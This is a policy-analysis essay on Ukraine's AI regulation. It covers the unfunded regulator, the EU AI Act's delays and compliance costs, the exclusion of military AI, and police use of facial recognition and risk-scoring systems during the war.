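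The regulator remains the weak point. When the Ministry of Digital Transformation held a public consultation on the national AI strategy in June 2026, the only participant was TELAS, an association of telecoms operators. It asked the government to designate an AI regulator that would not duplicate the powers of other bodies. The ministry agreed, and added to the strategy that the state should find the money and experts to set one up. So two years after the white paper, Ukraine had yet to choose or fund an AI regulator. Having only one participant is also a poor sign for a policy that relies on dialogue with industry, although the consultation lasted only two weeks and the working group gives companies another way to be heard.

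In September the bill was still under discussion. Roman Kyslyi, the chief AI officer at the Ministry's centre of excellence, told the industry that the Ministry would first help companies adapt to the EU AI Act and that "only then do we adopt legislation", according to the IT Ukraine Association's *Development of the AI Ecosystem and Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026). This is compatible with finishing a draft in December but does not suggest a quick vote. It is unclear whether the bill will reach the Cabinet on time. A complete draft law on artificial intelligence, *Проєкт Закону України «Про штучний інтелект»*, has been online since May 2026, but it seems to be a private proposal. It appeared on a constitutional law website a month before the working group first met. It borrows the vocabulary of the EU AI Act, so readers could easily mistake it for the official bill.

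### Whether the EU's delay is a reason to wait

The June 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. In January 2026, before the EU adopted the amendment, Stanislav Yukhymenko of the Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting, a Kyiv think tank, wrote that the EU's own trouble with its timetable would let Ukraine implement the Act "without haste", as European Pravda reported. He did not think Ukraine could avoid the Act, and warned that ignoring European standards would shut Ukrainian companies out of a very large market.

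He was right that a Ukrainian law with the original dates would have needed amending within months. But the EU has now fixed the new dates and kept the substance of the high-risk duties, so waiting saves much less work. The amendment did not postpone the EU's first bans, which have applied since February 2025. The delay therefore supports starting the high-risk duties later in Ukraine, which the white paper already allows. It is a weak reason to put off the law itself or the regulator, which will take longer to set up than a bill takes to draft.

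If Ukraine returned to its 2030 date, job applicants in Kyiv might get protection two years or more after applicants in Warsaw, who would have it under the Act from December 2027.

### An estimate of what compliance would cost

Yukhymenko also estimates that if 10 to 15 per cent of Ukrainian AI companies develop high-risk models, businesses could spend tens of millions of euros over three to five years on meeting all the Act's requirements. With 240 companies, that share would be 24 to 36. If, for illustration, the total were €30 million and 30 companies bore all of it, each would pay €1 million, or between €200,000 and about €330,000 a year. A twelve-person company would struggle to afford that. For most other companies, he expects the burden to be mainly organisational and legal, "less about money and more about discipline and time".

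The result depends heavily on the 10 to 15 per cent figure, which is an assumption rather than a count of what Ukrainian companies make. "Tens of millions" is also a wide range for a market worth nearly $420 million in 2025.

More importantly, the estimate does not separate out exporters, which have to comply whatever Ukraine does. European Pravda notes that a significant share of the sector already exports or plans to. To judge whether delay is worth it, the working group would need an estimate for companies that sell only in Ukraine and some estimate of the harm their systems do during the delay.

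## Whether the plan suits a country at war

The best-known Ukrainian AI is military, and the white paper does not cover it. In his foreword, Fedorov wrote that the state should not limit products that help fight the enemy.

### Why the white paper leaves out defence

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine argues that the country needs new technology to repel the invasion, and that limiting military AI through national law would weaken only Ukraine, because Russia would not do the same. It wants rules for military AI to come instead from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, through a new convention or changes to existing ones, with an effective way to check that states comply.

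This is a good argument against rules that would make Ukraine's forces less effective, such as a ban on drones that choose their own targets. It is less convincing against rules that would make a weapon work better. If Ukraine's army had to test whether its targeting software confuses Ukrainian vehicles with Russian ones, Russia would gain nothing from skipping the same test.

The army is also still bound by humanitarian law despite the exclusion. That law applies to Ukraine whether or not Russia obeys it, and in wartime it supplements human rights law without replacing it, as Kovalenko and Voinov (2024) explain in *Штучний інтелект та права людини*, a study for the Ukrainian Helsinki Human Rights Union. They note that by February 2024 Ukraine was also among 54 states that supported a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The declaration isn't legally binding, but Ukraine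 accepted it without waiting for Russia to do so.

A convention that bound both sides would need Russia's consent, and UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced agreement on binding rules, according to The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*. So in practice the Ministry's position probably means no new rules for military AI while the war lasts.

### Where defence ends

The white paper does not define the defence sector, but it lists law enforcement among the fields that need their own recommendations. The Ministry evidently does not count ordinary policing as defence.

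The EU AI Act is more precise. It excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Recital 24 of the Act justifies this on the grounds that national security remains each member state's responsibility and that international law is the better place for rules on lethal force. The Ukrainian exclusion resembles the EU's, as Kozhukhar and Petrenko say, but the reasons differ. The EU's main reason concerns who has the power to regulate, and does not imply that a country should avoid regulating its own army.

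Whether the EU's AI Act covers a tool that serves both soldiers and civilians depends on how it is used. If the police use a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies and they must make sure the system complies. A product sold for both military and police work falls under the Act from the start. The Act doesn't cover the army's use of such a product, or of a civilian product it adopts for military purposes.

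The table applies the EU's wording, and then the Ministry's argument about Russia, to several uses of AI.

| Use | Would the EU exclusion cover it? | Could a limit help Russia? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone software that finds a target | Yes | Yes |
| Facial recognition by soldiers at the front | Yes | Yes |
| Facial recognition by police looking for a thief | No | No |
| Street cameras with which police look for saboteurs | Unclear | Yes |
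| Software with which prosecutors sort war crimes evidence | Probably not | Not on the battlefield |
| A score for an offender's risk of reoffending | No | No |

Border guards do both civilian and military work. A system that screens travellers at a crossing is civilian, while one that detects incoming drones is military.

The saboteur case is hard because the EU's AI Act excludes national security as well as defence. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. In a country under invasion, officials could describe much police work as national security. If Ukraine copies the exclusion, its law will need to specify who decides what counts as national security and who can challenge that decision.

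### What the war adds to the case for going slowly

The Ministry and Dvorovyi both stress that the state is short of money and staff, and the war has also strained the industry. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that computing infrastructure is lacking and that skilled people are scarce because engineers have fled the war, although some still work remotely for Ukrainian employers. A small company that has lost engineers would struggle to spare one to write the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires.

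Speed matters most at the front. Defence industry executives told CSIS that Russian forces once took a month or more to adapt to a new Ukrainian technology and may now need only two or three days. A legal check lasting several weeks could outlast the product's advantage. But the EU AI Act would not require that check for a purely military product, so the need for speed is a reason to exclude defence and has little bearing on when a civilian law should start.

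CSIS names the absence of regulation as one of five reasons military AI developed quickly in Ukraine. Developers could respond to a request from the front and deploy the result immediately. The other four are the threat to the country's existence, an active civil society and private sector, direct contact between engineers and soldiers, and foreign help.

The study's history of Delta shows how informal methods can work better than official ones. Volunteers started the system in 2016 to combine data from drones, satellites, scouts and other sources for commanders, and the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023. An official rival, Dzvin, ran into bureaucracy and corruption, and the army never adopted it widely. Dzvin's failure shows the risks of state procurement, but AI rules played no part in it, and Delta gained AI features only later.

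A case study of this kind can show how developers worked and what probably helped them, but not how much the lack of rules contributed, because all five conditions were present together and CSIS does not compare Ukraine with a similar country that regulated military AI. EU countries also had no EU-wide AI law until August 2024, and the current law excludes the military, so the lack of such a law cannot by itself explain Ukraine's speed.

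CSIS also found that Ukraine had no long-term strategy for military AI, partly because of limited management capacity, and that most battlefield uses were still experimental. The Ministry of Defence later created a military AI centre, Defense AI Center A1, in spring 2026, according to the trade magazine *Компьютерное обозрение* (2026).

None of this applies much to a company that sells software for ranking CVs. No soldiers are waiting for its updates, and a month's delay to fix a biased ranking would not help Russia. The Ministry's point about money and staff does apply, because someone has to supervise such companies. Yet the government's draft plan would not put off creating a digital regulator until the war ends, so the war no longer seems to be a reason to have no regulator at all.

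### The state's own use of AI

The voluntary code places no duties on the police, prosecutors or courts, although they use some of the systems that can harm people most.

The Oxford AI Justice Atlas, a survey of AI in criminal justice, describes the Ukrainian systems as of June 2026. The largest is Safe City, a nationwide network of street cameras. In bigger cities it can recognise faces and number plates, and in some it alerts police when a particular person or car appears. By 2024 there were about two cameras for every 1,000 people. Human Rights Watch has criticised the lack of safeguards and cited cases where police officers and system operators had unauthorised access to personal data.

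Investigators also use Clearview AI, which searches a huge collection of faces gathered from social networks and other websites. Probation officers use Cassandra, a Ministry of Justice system that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, and judges may consider its score. The EU AI Act bans such predictions when they are based only on profiling and otherwise treats them as high-risk.

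This problem predates the full-scale invasion, since Safe City began with pilots in 2012 and Cassandra dates from 2020. The invasion has made it more serious, because martial law lets the state restrict rights further. Kovalenko and Voinov point out that under the European Convention on Human Rights, wartime restrictions must be exceptional, temporary and no broader than the emergency requires. A police force with no written limits on facial recognition will find it hard to prove that it meets those conditions. Kovalenko and Voinov want proper legal regulation partly because the same technology serves civilian and military purposes, and they warn that a lack of clear rules puts guarantees at risk in military uses as well. Their legal argument about risk does not establish how often Ukrainian agencies have broken the rules.

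Some of these systems are valuable. According to the Atlas, prosecutors have used software from Microsoft and Palantir to organise evidence in war crimes cases, of which Ukraine has opened more than 107,000. Facial recognition has helped the Prosecutor's Office for Crimea to identify children whom Russia had taken from orphanages. A ban without exceptions would put that work at risk, but the EU AI Act's restrictions on live facial recognition by police include an exception for targeted searches for abducted and missing people.

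Binding rules could even help the war effort. Hikvision and Dahua supply 74 per cent of Safe City's cameras, and the Atlas reports that Ukrainian authorities fear Russia is hacking the cameras to gather intelligence. A compulsory security standard for police cameras would protect people's privacy and make Russian spying harder.

Ukraine has no statute on AI in criminal justice, and its Criminal Procedure Code has no provisions on AI, although general data protection law applies. In June 2025, the OECD found a similar gap across government. Public bodies had no binding operating standards for high-risk AI, and the state had no central register of its AI systems. The Ministry's expert committee helped coordinate projects but had no authority to monitor them. Guidelines for public servants were voluntary and mainly addressed individual officials. The OECD arranged its advice around what Ukraine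 could manage during the war, and it recommended binding guidelines for public services as one of the next priorities.

The state could adopt these rules without waiting for a new regulator, because it can give orders to its own employees. Two judicial institutions have already done so. In December 2024 the High Anti-Corruption Court adopted binding principles for its internal use of AI, which forbid staff to upload official court documents to AI tools. A year later the Supreme Court's administration barred its employees from using AI to predict judgments or draft them automatically, and breaches can lead to disciplinary action. Both sets of rules are narrow, and the anti-corruption court's principles do not cover the administration of justice. Still, they show that a Ukrainian institution can set binding AI rules for its own staff in wartime with few resources.

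The Cabinet could start in the same way by requiring the police and ministries to list their AI systems, test them before use and name an official who answers for each one. The Ministry already maps AI projects across government, and the list could build on that work. A fully public list might help Russia, but the EU AI Act deals with a similar problem by keeping police entries in a non-public part of its register. The greater weakness is that agencies would still largely supervise themselves.

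Binding law does not always protect people, however. A bill submitted in February 2024 would have expanded video surveillance and put it under a single national system. According to The Cairo Review, what appears to be the same proposal would let the Interior Ministry identify people in real time and keep their data for up to 15 years. The Atlas gives conflicting accounts of the bill's fate, describing it both as withdrawn in September 2025 and as still under consideration in June 2026. If parliament passed such a law before adopting the EU's limits, it would give the police a firmer legal basis for surveillance and people little new protection. The Cairo Review also warns that officials could turn wartime tools on journalists or political opponents after the war, though its examples all come from countries other than Ukraine.

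### Separate rules for wartime

Vitaliy Goncharuk headed Ukraine's expert committee on AI from 2020 to 2022, when the government adopted its first AI policy, the 2020 concept. Civil society groups objected to parts of the draft, and the drafters removed many provisions on defence and cybersecurity to avoid complaints. In Futurium's *The War in Ukraine and AI Regulation*, written after the full-scale invasion, Goncharuk calls that a mistake. He thinks the drafters should have written separate provisions for peacetime and wartime, so that Ukraine would have had a plan ready when Russia attacked.

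His main evidence is that volunteers and private companies built most of the new military AI, often ignoring privacy rules. He suggests that Ukraine might have done worse on the battlefield if they had followed the law strictly. He names no system that a privacy rule would have stopped, so it is hard to tell how large the effect would have been. He also claims that some of the people who delayed the concept were Russian agents. His only support for this is their later pro-Russian statements, and the claim does not answer the human rights groups' objections.

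The proposal is better than the evidence for it. Written wartime rules could limit emergency powers in advance. They could also settle what happens to personal data after the war, which Goncharuk specifically wants. But it is hard to decide when such rules should end. Ukraine has been under martial law since February 2022, so wartime rules would have applied for more than four years and come to seem normal. Each exception would need its own expiry date, and parliament would have to vote to renew it.

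Goncharuk also wants small countries to have special regimes rather than blindly copy the laws of large ones. EU accession requirements leave limited room for this, but the AI Act allows some flexibility. Article 46 lets a national authority temporarily approve a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. That would cover some emergencies without a second set of rules for the whole civilian economy.

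### Whether the EU's law ignores Ukrainian AI

Oleksii Kostenko, whom ZN.UA identifies as the head of a laboratory on technology and law at Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences, thinks the planned law relies too heavily on the EU's AI Act. In ZN.UA's *The Shield Must Be Cheaper Than the Sword* (2026), he argues that the EU wrote the Act for AI that recommends music, scores loan applications and sorts CVs, whereas Ukrainian AI guides drones to their targets when jamming cuts them off from their operators. He would use the Act only for general principles, definitions and the system of state regulation, and write the rest to suit Ukraine.

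He is right about the difference, but both the EU and the Ministry deliberately left weapons out. Ukrainians also apply for loans and jobs during the war, and a law can still protect them even if it doesn't cover drones. His criticism matters more for military technology that is later used at home, since Ukraine will need clear rules for police who adopt military software. The EU's test, which looks at how someone uses a system, already provides a starting point.

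Kostenko wants the law to distinguish technologies that favour defence from those that favour attack, instead of using the EU's risk tiers. He borrows the idea from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, who argues that freedom survives more easily where defence is cheaper than attack. Kostenko's example is an interceptor drone that costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a million-dollar missile. But he concedes that the same recognition software can steer an interceptor or a strike drone, and concludes that the law should govern how people use a technology. That concession undermines his proposal to classify the technologies themselves and brings him close to the EU's approach.

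Some of his other ideas, such as recognising AI systems as legal persons, have little to do with the war. His most important demand is a law that defines what the state may not do with cameras, data and algorithms, and makes officials liable if they break it. The EU AI Act would help with this more than he acknowledges, because it sets specific limits on police use of live facial recognition. Ukraine would lose those limits if it kept only the Act's general sections.
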